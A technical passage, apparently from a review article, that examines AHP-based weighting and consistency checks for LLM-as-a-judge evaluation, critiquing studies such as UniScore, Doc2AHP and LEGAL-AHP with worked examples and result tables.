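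$$l'=l+(m-l)\gamma,\qquad u'=u-(u-m)\gamma.$$

Suppose the judge gives correctness a 3 against completeness, and the range starts one step to either side, at (2, 3, 4). If the judge's confidence is 0.5, the range narrows to (2.5, 3, 3.5). The range for completeness against correctness is the reciprocals of these values in reverse order, (1/3.5, 1/3, 1/2.5), or about (0.286, 0.333, 0.400).

To keep the example short, suppose that the judge is fully confident about the other two comparisons, so that they stay at exactly 5 for correctness against clarity and 3 for completeness against clarity. The next step takes the geometric mean of each row three times, once each for the low, likely and high values. For correctness this gives

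$$\sqrt[3]{2.5\times5}=2.321,\qquad \sqrt[3]{3\times5}=2.466,\qquad \sqrt[3]{3.5\times5}=2.596.$$

Dividing everything by 3.872, the sum of the likely values, gives a range for each weight. Averaging the three numbers in each range gives a single number, called the centroid, and rescaling the centroids gives weights that add up to 1.

| Criterion | Low | Likely | High | Fuzzy AHP weight | Ordinary AHP weight |
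|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.636 | 0.637 |
| Completeness | 0.245 | 0.258 | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| Clarity | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

These steps raise answer A's total only from 0.453 to 0.454. Even with zero confidence in all three comparisons, the weight of correctness falls only to 0.631 and A's total rises only to 0.457. The changes are small because the ranges are nearly symmetrical, so averaging their ends gives a value close to the middle.

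He and colleagues say that fuzzy AHP gives less weight to unreliable judgements, but the effect here is very small. With zero confidence in the comparison of correctness with completeness, the ratio of their weights falls from 2.47 to 2.40, whereas leaving the comparison out and relying on the other two would lower it to 5/3, or 1.67. Wider starting ranges would have a larger effect, but a doubtful 3 would still count as roughly a 3. He and colleagues found that fuzzy AHP was usually at least as accurate as ordinary AHP, but shifts this small can only change very close verdicts.

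### Weights from data

If there is some outside measure of quality, the weights can come from that instead of anyone's opinion. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, present a method of this kind called UniScore. (They contrast it with Lu and colleagues' method, in which, they say, the model judges how much more important one criterion is than another. In fact, Lu and colleagues decided against asking this.) For Amazon reviews of software, where the outside measure is the number of "helpful" votes, UniScore works as follows:

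1. It takes the reviews with the most and the fewest votes, for example the top and bottom 1 per cent.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores each of these reviews from 1 to 5 on clarity of sentiment, expertise, specificity and consistency. A fifth criterion, length, needs no judge.
3. For each criterion, UniScore measures how far the scores of the two groups differ.
4. It converts the differences between criteria into a comparison matrix and calculates the weights from the principal eigenvector.

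The measure in the third step is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of scores in the two groups, $M$ is their average, and $H$ is entropy in bits, which measures how spread out a distribution is, then

$$d=\sqrt{H(M)-\tfrac12H(P)-\tfrac12H(Q)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they have no scores in common. If criterion $i$ has a larger distance than criterion $j$, the matrix entry is $a_{ij}=1+8(d_i-d_j)$, which lies between 1 and 9. For example, distances of 0.60 and 0.35 give an entry of 3. A criterion gets a minus sign if the low group scored higher on it.

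The last two steps are hard to justify. The distances are already numbers, so dividing each by their total would give weights without a matrix. Bang and colleagues do not test whether AHP improves on this simpler method.

For the Amazon reviews, UniScore's weights were 0.47 for length, 0.18 for specificity, 0.17 for expertise, −0.11 for clarity of sentiment and −0.07 for consistency. Bang and colleagues prefer these to the weights from linear regression, which gave length 0.79 and made expertise and specificity slightly negative. But regression estimates what expertise adds once length is known, while UniScore assesses each criterion on its own. If long reviews also tend to be specific, UniScore counts much of the same information twice. Neither set of weights expresses importance in the usual AHP sense, because both include negative weights, and a standard for reviews would not take points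 off for qualities such as consistency.

Bang and colleagues tested UniScore on three datasets. The second consists of machine-written summaries that people had rated by how much of the key information each summary kept. The third consists of tweets labelled as depressive or not. For the tweets, F1 combines the share of depressive tweets that the method finds with the share of the tweets it flags as depressive that are correctly flagged.

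| Method | Reviews, Spearman | Summaries, Spearman | Tweets, F1 | Tweets, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniScore | 0.430 | 0.177 | 0.735 | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.408 | 0.178 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| Linear regression | 0.376 | 0.160 | 0.728 | 0.784 |
| Random weights | 0.103 | 0.121 | 0.696 | 0.765 |

On reviews, UniScore beat the neural network at all three cut-offs in the main results, and its weights are much easier to explain. It was about level with the network on summaries. On tweets, it had the highest F1 but lower accuracy than regression or the network. Bang and colleagues nevertheless write that UniScore outperforms every alternative on every measure.

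They also reject simple averaging because it ignores differences between criteria, but they never test it. This is a serious gap, especially for the tweets, where random weights (some of which could be negative) were almost as accurate as UniScore's.

### Weights from people

Human experts can set weights in the traditional way. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research everyday questions, annotators give each pass-or-fail criterion a weight, and a report's score is the share of the total weight it earns. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scoring scheme for language models in finance, lists AHP among five ways to derive weights for a particular use. The method it describes as most rigorous is to record whether real reviewers accept or reject a model's work and fit the weights to those decisions.

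However, it uses equal weights for its own headline scores. The gap between the leading models and the open-weights baseline is so large that no plausible weights would reverse it. Anyone can check whether plausible weights would change their own results before assembling a panel of experts.

People who agree on how responses compare on each criterion may still weight the criteria differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a case in which seven people all found response A more cautious and response B more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B. The 21 language models in the study also split, 8 to 13. Judging caution or directness more carefully would not settle this disagreement, and an average of the seven people's weights might not represent anyone's view.

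Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in fields such as healthcare, a model may lack the knowledge to judge which criteria matter most, and they suggest adding comparisons from experts. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* introduces LEGAL-AHP, a benchmark that experts annotated following AHP, so researchers can compare both a model's intermediate judgements and its final choice with those of the experts.

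### The case for equal weights

Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model predicts an outcome, such as a student's success in graduate school, by adding up weighted measures such as test scores and earlier grades. Dawes called a model "improper" if its weights were not the statistically best ones. Models with equal weights often predicted nearly as well as models with fitted weights, and better than experts who judged the same information as a whole. This is encouraging for splitting an evaluation into criteria, but it suggests that weighting them carefully may add little.

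A short calculation shows why. Rescale the scores on $k$ criteria so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that any two criteria have the same correlation $\rho$. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the weighted total has variance $(1-\rho)\sum w_i^2+\rho$. The equal-weight total has variance $(1-\rho)/k+\rho$, and this is also the covariance between the two totals. The correlation between them is therefore

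$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)/k+\rho}{(1-\rho)\sum w_i^2+\rho}}.$$

For Lu and colleagues' ten weights, $\sum w_i^2$ is 0.137. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the weighted and equal-weight totals correlate at 0.98, even though the first weight is seven times the last. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the totals correlate at 0.86.

If the totals are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of $r$, they put a random pair of answers in opposite orders with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$. This is 6 per cent for a correlation of 0.98 and 17 per cent for 0.86. In the first case, the weights could raise pairwise accuracy by at most 6 points, and only if every verdict they changed had been wrong. Lu and colleagues' criteria for essays overlapped heavily, so their weights may have had little effect. We can't tell from their experiment because they didn't try equal weights.

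Weights matter most when criteria conflict. An answer that is better on every criterion wins under any set of positive weights. If the three criteria conflicted across a whole set of answers as they do for the burn answers, with an average correlation of −0.3 between them, totals from the burn weights and from equal weights would have a correlation of only 0.64. The two sets of weights would rank about 28 per cent of pairs differently. Benchmarks such as JudgeBench, which pair answers of similar quality, probably contain more such conflicts than everyday use does.

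### Equal weights and equal influence

The calculation assumes that scores are equally spread out on every criterion, but a judge's scores usually aren't. Suppose that on a 10-point scale the judge scores A at 9 and B at 4 for clarity, but A at 5 and B at 7 for correctness. With equal weights, the 5-point gap in clarity influences the verdict two and a half times as much as the 2-point gap in correctness. AHP's pairwise shares do not remove the problem, since a judge that habitually says "strongly better" on one criterion and "weakly better" on another will still give the first more influence.

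*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. It defines the gain $\Delta_k$ of criterion $k$ as the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. If the criterion has weight $w_k$, its effective weight is $w_k\Delta_k$. Two criteria with the same nominal weight can therefore have very different effects if the judge's scores separate answers more sharply on one of them.

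Fan and colleagues used the true labels, which a user would not normally have, to rescale the scores so that all the gains were equal. This made the results worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of answers ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2 per cent.

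*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) proposes weighting criteria by how certain the judge is. A judge can check length or format almost infallibly but is much less certain about tone or helpfulness, and equal weights don't account for this. Weighting by certainty makes sense for reducing errors, but the criteria a judge is most certain about may not be the most important. For example, a judge may be quite sure that an answer has numbered steps and unsure whether ice is bad for burns, and a score based on certainty alone would give more weight to the numbered steps.

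### Tests against equal weights

Xie and colleagues tested their weights on a fixed set of human scores. Their annotators rated corrected sentences on meaning, edits and fluency, and gave each an overall score. The overall scores correlated at 0.876 with totals that used the model's AHP weights and at 0.854 with plain averages. Xie and colleagues say AHP weights are better "at a relaxed significance level", which presumably means the difference fails the usual 5 per cent test.

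They also report Cronbach's alpha values of 0.76 to 0.82 for three kinds of text as evidence that the weights are reliable. But alpha measures how strongly several scores rise and fall together. For three criteria, these values correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and weights make little difference when criteria are that correlated.

In another of their tests, the difference was much larger. On SEEDA, a collection of human judgements of grammar corrections, GPT-4's weights raised the share of sentence pairs put in the right order from 64.8 per cent with equal weights to 77.6 per cent. At least one pair in eight must have changed order, which is surprising with only three criteria. This may be because GPT-4 saw each correction when it set the weights, and its judgement of the correction influenced them. Weights from Llama 3 70B gave only 63.1 per cent, slightly less than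 equal weights, although Llama may also have supplied the scores in that version.

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that AHP weights can help. On six benchmarks, they compared weighting methods using the same criteria and yes-or-no verdicts. A tie counted as half right, so unequal weights could not score higher merely by breaking ties. The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent for equal weights, weights that a model assigned directly in one reply, Shen and colleagues' method of reducing the weights of correlated criteria, and AHP.

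| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Reduced for overlap | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

AHP improved on equal weights by an average of 2.6 points and did best on every benchmark. Asking the model for weights directly gained 0.2 points. Making each comparison separately seems to matter, because when Yang and colleagues put all the comparisons for a question into one request, the average gain fell to 0.9 points and accuracy on JudgeBench was slightly lower than with equal weights. This is a reason to doubt methods that produce a whole matrix from one prompt, as in the cyber security example.

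The 2.6-point gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark. The gain also depends on which model checks the criteria. With four other models, it averaged about 1.75 points, although AHP still beat equal weights in 23 of 24 comparisons. The weights also helped in training. A small Qwen model trained using AHP-weighted scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.1 per cent for one trained using equally weighted scores.

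Much of the improvement may have little to do with how important each criterion is. Reducing the weights of overlapping criteria gained 1.7 points, about two thirds as much as AHP, without any information about which criteria matter more. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) applied the same kind of weights to fixed criteria and fixed judgements and found no consistent benefit. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, equal weights were the most accurate, and with Llama 3.1 405B, adjusting for overlap gained only 0.27 points. The benefit presumably depends on how much the original criteria overlap.

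Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the official importance weights of a benchmark called PointRubric. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights did better in four, worse in four and the same in two. But the study defined the better answer as the one that met more criteria, so an answer that met two minor criteria ranked above one that met a single vital criterion. This test therefore can't show whether importance weights lead to better judgements, only whether they happen to offset the judge's errors. Weights that a small neural network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten combinations, usually by two points or less.

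AHP weights take a lot of computation for an improvement of this size. With GPT-4.1, Yang and colleagues used between 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per question, depending on the benchmark, before judging any answer. This is easier to justify when there are many answers to the same question. For two answers to a question that won't come up again, it is probably better to remove duplicate criteria and use equal weights, unless one criterion, such as avoiding harmful medical advice, clearly matters more than the rest.

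## Checking whether the comparisons agree with one another

The comparisons in the burn example were slightly inconsistent, because two of them implied a 9 for correctness against clarity and the judge gave a 5. AHP measures the size of such mismatches and rejects a matrix if they are too large. This check is attractive for LLM judges because it doesn't need labelled answers or human graders. However, a matrix can pass the check and still be wrong, so the result is easy to misread.

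### The consistency ratio

The consistency index (CI) and consistency ratio (CR) measure how far the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of a matrix of $n$ items exceeds $n$, its value under perfect consistency:

$$CI=\frac{\lambda_{\max}-n}{n-1},\qquad CR=\frac{CI}{RI}.$$

Sato and Tan, in *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why the formula for the CI divides by $n-1$. The eigenvalues of a comparison matrix always add up to $n$, so the CI is the average of the $n-1$ eigenvalues other than the largest, with the sign reversed. In a consistent matrix, those are all zero.

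RI is the random index, the average CI of matrices filled in at random. It makes matrices of different sizes comparable. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* reproduces Saaty's values:

| Items | RI |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.49 |

Two items need only one comparison, which has no others to conflict with, so RI is zero and the consistency ratio can't be calculated. When a judge compares only two answers on each criterion, as in the burn example, AHP can therefore check the consistency of the criteria weights but not of the judgements of the answers.

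For three items, $\lambda_{\max}=1+t+1/t$, where $t$ is the cube root of $a_{12}a_{23}/a_{13}$. With correctness, completeness and clarity as items 1, 2 and 3, this gives:

| 1 against 2 | 2 against 3 | 1 against 3 | $\lambda_{\max}$ | CI | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.039 | 0.019 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.136 | 0.068 | 0.12 |
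| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 4.333 | 0.667 | 1.15 |

Saaty's usual limit for the consistency ratio is 0.10, so the burn matrix (3, 3, 5) passes. A judge that replies "3" every time narrowly fails, although it puts the criteria in a sensible order. In the last row, the judge ranks correctness above completeness, completeness above clarity, and clarity above correctness. This cycle is more inconsistent than the average random matrix.

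### The 0.10 limit and its critics

The limit of 0.10 allows a matrix up to a tenth of the average inconsistency of random answers. It is a convention, and there is no proof that weights are sound below it and unsound above it. Sato and Tan cite one study that discarded matrices above 0.10 and another that discarded them above 0.15. The limit of 0.15, which He and colleagues also use, would pass the judge that always replies "3". According to Sato and Tan, Saaty later described the index as a way to find judgements that the decision maker should reconsider.

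With three criteria, a matrix passes the test if $a_{12}a_{23}$ is within a factor of about 2.76 of $a_{13}$. This is not very demanding. A judge that picked each comparison at random from the 17 values on the Saaty scale (1 to 9 and the reciprocals) would pass 22 per cent of the time, since 1,087 of the 4,913 possible matrices pass. But a judge with strong preferences can fail even when those preferences are consistent. If it rates correctness 5 times as important as completeness, and completeness 5 times as important as clarity, it should rate correctness 25 times as important as clarity. The scale stops at 9, and (5, 5, 9) fails with a CR of 0.101.

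With more criteria, the limit rejects many reasonable matrices. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) simulated matrices like those a thoughtful person would produce, and the share that passed fell sharply as the number of items grew. It instead recommends a test based on preference reversals, where the final weights rank two items in the opposite order to the judge's own comparison.

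Yet a large matrix can also pass despite a glaring contradiction. Suppose a judge compares seven criteria, calls almost all of them equal, and gives the cycle (3, 3, 1/3) for three of them. With only three criteria, that cycle had a CR of 1.15. With seven, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 7.635 and the CR is 0.08, so the matrix passes, because the many comparisons that agree outweigh the three that don't. Looking for cycles directly is therefore worthwhile, and easy to do by computer.

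The CR can also reflect a researcher's choices more than a judge's. Lu and colleagues' matrix for ten criteria, with 3 everywhere above the diagonal, has

$$\lambda_{\max}=1+3\,(q+q^2+\dots+q^9)=11.52,\qquad q=3^{-0.2},$$

so its CI is 0.169 and its CR is 0.113, slightly above the limit. If they had used 2 instead of 3, the CR would have been 0.04, and with 5 it would have been 0.26. The model's ranking is the same in each case and contains no contradictions.

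Bang and colleagues compute their matrices from data with a formula and state that the matrices are consistent by design, which is nearly true. Distances of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10 between the good and bad reviews would give the entries (3, 3, 5), as in the burn example. Distances of 1, 0.5 and 0 would give (5, 5, 9), which narrowly fails the consistency test. In either case, the CR measures the consistency of the formula's output, not of anyone's judgement.

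### How consistent the models are

Wu and colleagues used the documents on family hotels described earlier to measure the CR of matrices from three language models. They compared a single model that fills in the matrix directly, a debate in which several agents negotiate, and their own system, Doc2AHP, which repairs the matrix at the end. They ran each method five times. The table gives the mean CR, with the share of matrices under 0.10 in brackets.

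| Model | Single model | Debate | Doc2AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 (71%) | 0.290 (0%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.141 (87%) | 0.007 (100%) | 0.053 (100%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.043 (89%) | 0.011 (100%) | 0.033 (100%) |

Larger models were more consistent on average but still produced some very inconsistent matrices. The worst from the single 70B model had a CR of 1.39, higher than that of the three-item cycle. Debate worked well for the two larger models but failed completely for the small one. Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to weak agents misleading each other instead of correcting each other's errors.

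These pass rates may not carry over to other tasks. The same researchers built *CritLens*, in which GPT-5.2 draws up criteria from customer reviews and compares them with one another. Only 57.3 per cent of its 117 matrices met the limit, compared with 89 per cent for the same model in the hotel test. The wording of the prompt and the choice of criteria presumably affect the pass rate a good deal.

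People find the task hard too. For LEGAL-AHP, the benchmark introduced in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, ten pairs of law students each annotated two sets of legal questions after training with an expert in the method. They chose three to seven criteria and compared them. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. They don't report how many failed for each reason, so the share that exceeded the consistency limit is unknown. The three annotations they kept for trademark questions had consistency ratios between 0.043 and 0.047.

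### Cycles in judgements of answers

LLM judges also contradict themselves when they compare answers, with or without AHP. A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are intransitive, so no ranking can satisfy all of them. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 does this to a significant extent, and an earlier attempt to prevent it with six prompt templates achieved little. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for such patterns in groups of three models, some close in quality and some far apart. It counted a preference as a win only if it passed a threshold, but the patterns were much the same without thresholds.

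Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models on 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. They then calculated two measures:

- **Intra-pair instability** is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- **Weak total order violation** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed.

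Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, Qwen3-4B on 44.4 per cent and Llama 3 8B on 76.2 per cent. Human graders had an instability of 0.332 on complex tasks, and 6.5 of their 30 verdicts would have had to change to be consistent.

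The two measures overlap, because every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. An instability of 0.332 therefore accounts for about five of the human graders' 6.5 changes, so most of their incoherence apparently came from conflicting verdicts on the same pair rather than from cycles. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites work showing that sensitivity to order and cycles undermine rankings. The CR can detect only some of this incoherence, because an AHP judge normally compares each pair once and so has no chance to give conflicting verdicts on it.

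### Asking again

When a matrix fails, the simplest response is to ask the judge for a new one. This makes sense if the first failure was a chance error. But repeating the request until a matrix passes selects for consistency whether or not the judgments are accurate. With three criteria, a judge that answered at random would pass within ten attempts 92 per cent of the time. Evaluators who do this should therefore record how many attempts each matrix took.

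Asking again only about the comparisons that clash is more informative. Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025), in *Improving AHP Consistency through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models*, suggest this for human decision makers, with a language model helping them. Software calculates the consistency ratio. If it is too high, the model explains the conflict in plain language, asks the person for reasons, and lets the person revise the comparisons, repeating this until the ratio is acceptable. Maceika and colleagues object to automatic repairs, one of which gets the ratio below 0.0001, because the result may no longer express what the person meant.

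The paper's one example uses four criteria for construction projects: psychological, economic, strategic and location. It takes a matrix from an earlier study and reverses one comparison, so that the psychological criterion is 3 times as important as the economic one instead of a third as important. This raised the consistency ratio (CR) to 0.223. When given the matrix and the ratio, ChatGPT 5.2 identified two groups of three criteria whose comparisons conflicted. Both groups included the reversed comparison.

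Simple arithmetic finds the same error. For any three criteria $i$, $j$ and $k$, the quantity $a_{ij}a_{jk}/a_{ik}$ equals 1 if the comparisons agree:

| Criteria | With the altered comparison | With the original |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological, economic, strategic | 9 | 1 |
| Psychological, economic, location | 7.5 | 0.83 |
| Psychological, strategic, location | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Economic, strategic, location | 1 | 1 |

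ChatGPT's response also included the advice to "soften extreme 5s", which was poor advice because the 5s were in the original matrix and the most inconsistent group of comparisons doesn't contain one. Maceika and colleagues did not test the procedure on real users, so it is unclear whether people would revise the right comparisons or just the ones mentioned in the response.

Their argument is also harder to apply when an LLM is the judge. A person who misunderstood the task may have a real opinion that conversation can bring out, but a model told that its consistency ratio is too high may just choose numbers that lower it. It is safer to ask again about the suspicious pair in a new conversation, without mentioning the conflict or the earlier reply.

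### Repairing the matrix by calculation

He and colleagues correct individual entries. If a comparison $a_{ik}$ is far from the value $a_{ij}a_{jk}$ that two other comparisons imply, they replace it with that value, adjust the reciprocal to match, and keep the result within the Saaty scale. They make a limited number of these corrections and recalculate the ratio. If it is still above 0.15, they discard the matrix and have the model make all the comparisons again.

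Wu and colleagues instead look for the weights that fit all the comparisons best. They minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\ln a_{ij}-\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}\right)^2,$$

the sum of squared errors on a logarithmic scale, on which being three times too high is as bad as being three times too low. Without further conditions, the solution is the geometric mean again. Doc2AHP adds conditions from a "leader" agent, such as that safety must be at least 3 times as important as cost, and then rounds the resulting ratios to the Saaty scale.

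Both methods can turn nonsense into a matrix that looks perfect. Take the cycle in which correctness beats completeness, completeness beats clarity, and clarity beats correctness, each by 3 to 1. Changing any one of the three comparisons can make the matrix consistent, and nothing in the matrix indicates which one is wrong. Least squares gives all three criteria the same weight. Applied to the burn answers, the four repairs give:

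| Repair | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | A's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness against clarity becomes 9 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.423 | B |
| Correctness against completeness becomes 1/9 | 0.077 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.769 | A |
| Completeness against clarity becomes 1/9 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.692 | 0.641 | A |
| Least squares | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.611 | A |

All four matrices have a CR of exactly 0. Each of the three criteria ranks first in one of them, and the answer that recommends ice wins in three of the four. A reader who sees only the final ratio would think the judge had been completely coherent.

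A leader agent, which is also a language model, doesn't solve this problem. If it requires correctness to be at least 3 times as important as completeness, least squares gives weights of 0.523 for correctness, 0.174 for completeness and 0.302 for clarity. The leader's requirement has put clarity above completeness, although the judge rated completeness 3 times as important as clarity.

Repair is easier to justify when there are four or more criteria and only one error, because the bad comparison then conflicts with several others, as in the construction example. Even so, an evaluator can learn almost nothing about the judge from the ratio after a repair. After Doc2AHP's repairs, the matrices from the small Llama model had a lower mean CR than those from GPT-5.2. In *CritLens*, repair reduced the mean CR from 0.105 to 0.007. That is far below the limit of 0.10, probably because the system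 starts the repair from a matrix computed from the weights, and such a matrix is almost consistent by construction. An evaluator should report the ratio before any repair and check whether the repair changed which answer won.

### What a low ratio cannot show

A judge can be consistently wrong. If the judge in the burn example got every comparison backwards, clarity would have a weight of 0.637 and correctness 0.105, and answer A would win by 0.719 to 0.281. The CR would still be 0.03. This is intentional, since Sato and Tan require an inconsistency index to stay the same when all the preferences are reversed.

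A judge that rates everything as equal gets a perfect consistency score of 0, even if it hasn't actually compared anything. Lu and colleagues' models tended to call criteria "almost the same" in importance, so they would have passed this check easily.

Position bias can also pass unnoticed, because the judge makes each comparison in only one order and AHP fills in the reverse by taking the reciprocal. Suppose three criteria are equally important, but the judge always rates the one named first as twice as important. If the evaluator names them in the same order throughout, the comparisons are (2, 2, 2). The weights are then 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, which reflect only the order of the names, and the CR is 0.05.

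To detect this, ask about each pair in both orders and multiply the two ratios. The product should be 1. For example, a judge might say that correctness is 4 times as important as completeness, but call them equal when completeness comes first. The product is 4. If the judge inflates whichever item comes first by a factor $b$, then

$$r_{ij}=b\,\frac{w_i}{w_j},\qquad r_{ji}=b\,\frac{w_j}{w_i},\qquad r_{ij}\,r_{ji}=b^2,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{r_{ij}}{r_{ji}}}=\frac{w_i}{w_j}.$$

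In the example $b$ is 2, and the corrected ratio is also 2. Real bias is unlikely to be so regular, so the pattern across many pairs matters more than any one product. If most products are above 1, the judge favours the first item, but if they are scattered on both sides of 1, it is probably erratic. Yang and colleagues' rule of recording a tie when the choice changes with the order is sensible, but under it a judge that always chose the first item would produce a matrix of ones with a CR of 0. Reporting how often the choice changed is therefore important.

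Finally, a judge can give a different matrix each time, even if each one is consistent. Only repeating the whole procedure, preferably at least five times, shows how much the weights move and whether the winner changes. Repeats are useless if the software returns stored replies, and they reveal little if the model's settings make its output nearly deterministic. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, offer an alternative for that case. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and made small changes to the prompt that should not matter: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They went on to compare a judge with humans only if its scores remained stable.

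Stability does not guarantee validity either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores 97.3 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3 per cent, but Llama agreed less well with human ratings. On mathematics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with those ratings, against 0.51 for Qwen. Different judges can also agree with one another without agreeing closely with humans. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three recent models ranked three ways of generating legal analyses in the same order on every criterion, but even the best model, GPT-5.5, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with human judgements.

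### Whether a lower ratio means better verdicts

A low CR could still be useful if verdicts based on consistent matrices were right more often, but the evidence from people is discouraging. Sato and Tan had 370 Japanese students rank four political issues directly and also compare them in pairs. If inconsistency distorts weights, students whose two rankings differed more should have had a higher CR. But the mean CR was about 0.2 both for students whose rankings agreed closely and for the rest, with no significant difference ($p=0.64$).

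In a second survey, 371 students compared four features of a job, such as salary and location, and later said whether the resulting weights described their preferences. The mean CR was 0.207 among those who strongly agreed and 0.209 among those who strongly disagreed. The reported significance test ($p=0.49$) appears to be wrong, since its degrees of freedom match the bars of the histograms and not the number of students, but the averages alone give little reason to trust the CR. (Maceika and colleagues cite these results as numerical simulations, although they come from real surveys.)

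Sato and Tan propose a new index that also includes the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues, which cancel out in the CI. In the second survey, the index's mean rose steadily from 0.20 among students who strongly agreed with their weights to 0.58 among those who strongly disagreed. This result is promising, but they tested the index only on the same two surveys that had shown the CR's weakness. With three criteria, the index is no improvement on the CR, because both rank matrices in the same order.

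For language models, the most direct evidence in favour of the consistency step comes from Wu and colleagues, who ranked 20 family hotels with and without it. Without it, NDCG fell from 0.993 to 0.977 for the top five hotels and from 0.961 to 0.953 for the top ten. However, they tested only one scenario, and in their main results the full system scored 0.974 for the top five in that same scenario. The full system's two top-five scores differ by 0.019, which is more than the 0.016 drop without the consistency step. The version without the step also generated its matrices in a single pass, so it may have lost the benefit of averaging several agents' judgements.

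Another comparison in the same study gave the opposite result. With GPT-5.2 on the family hotels, debate produced a lower mean CR than a single model (0.011 against 0.043) but a worse ranking, with an NDCG of 0.912 against 0.950 for the top five and 0.900 against 0.964 for the top ten. This shows that a method can improve the ratio without improving the ranking. It doesn't show that consistency does harm, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

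In LEGAL-AHP, the annotations that passed the check agreed with the benchmark's original answers on 60 to 93 per cent of questions, depending on the subject. LEGAL-AHP does not report the same figure for the discarded annotations, so we can't tell whether discarding them helped.

He and colleagues also treat the CR as a measure of confidence. One of their methods combines the AHP score with a direct score and gives the AHP score a weight of $e^{-7CR}$, which is about 0.8 for the burn matrix and 0.35 at their CR limit of 0.15. The method assumes that AHP scores become less accurate as the CR rises, but they do not compare accuracy at low and high CRs. The CR also measures only how consistently a judge compares the importance of the criteria, so a judge could weight correctness and clarity with perfect consistency and still misjudge which answer is correct.

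Feng and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between consistency and accuracy, but they compared whole models rather than individual verdicts. Across their 13 models, the two measures of inconsistency had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two benchmarks that have known answers. Models that contradict themselves less are usually better judges, perhaps because more capable models do better at both. This can help an evaluator without labelled answers choose a judge, but not decide which of that judge's verdicts to trust.

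## Scoring the answers and combining the results

Even with perfectly consistent weights, the judge still has to assess the answers. The judge can compare them in pairs under each criterion, as in the burn example, or rate each answer on its own, in which case AHP supplies only the weights. The choice affects the cost, the kinds of error the judge makes, and whether an answer's rank depends on which other answers are in the set.

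### Comparing answers or rating them

Lu and colleagues use full AHP. Their judge sees two answers and one criterion, and picks one of five replies instead of using the whole Saaty scale:

| Reply | Entry for $i$ against $j$ |
|---|---|
| Answer $i$ is better | 5 |
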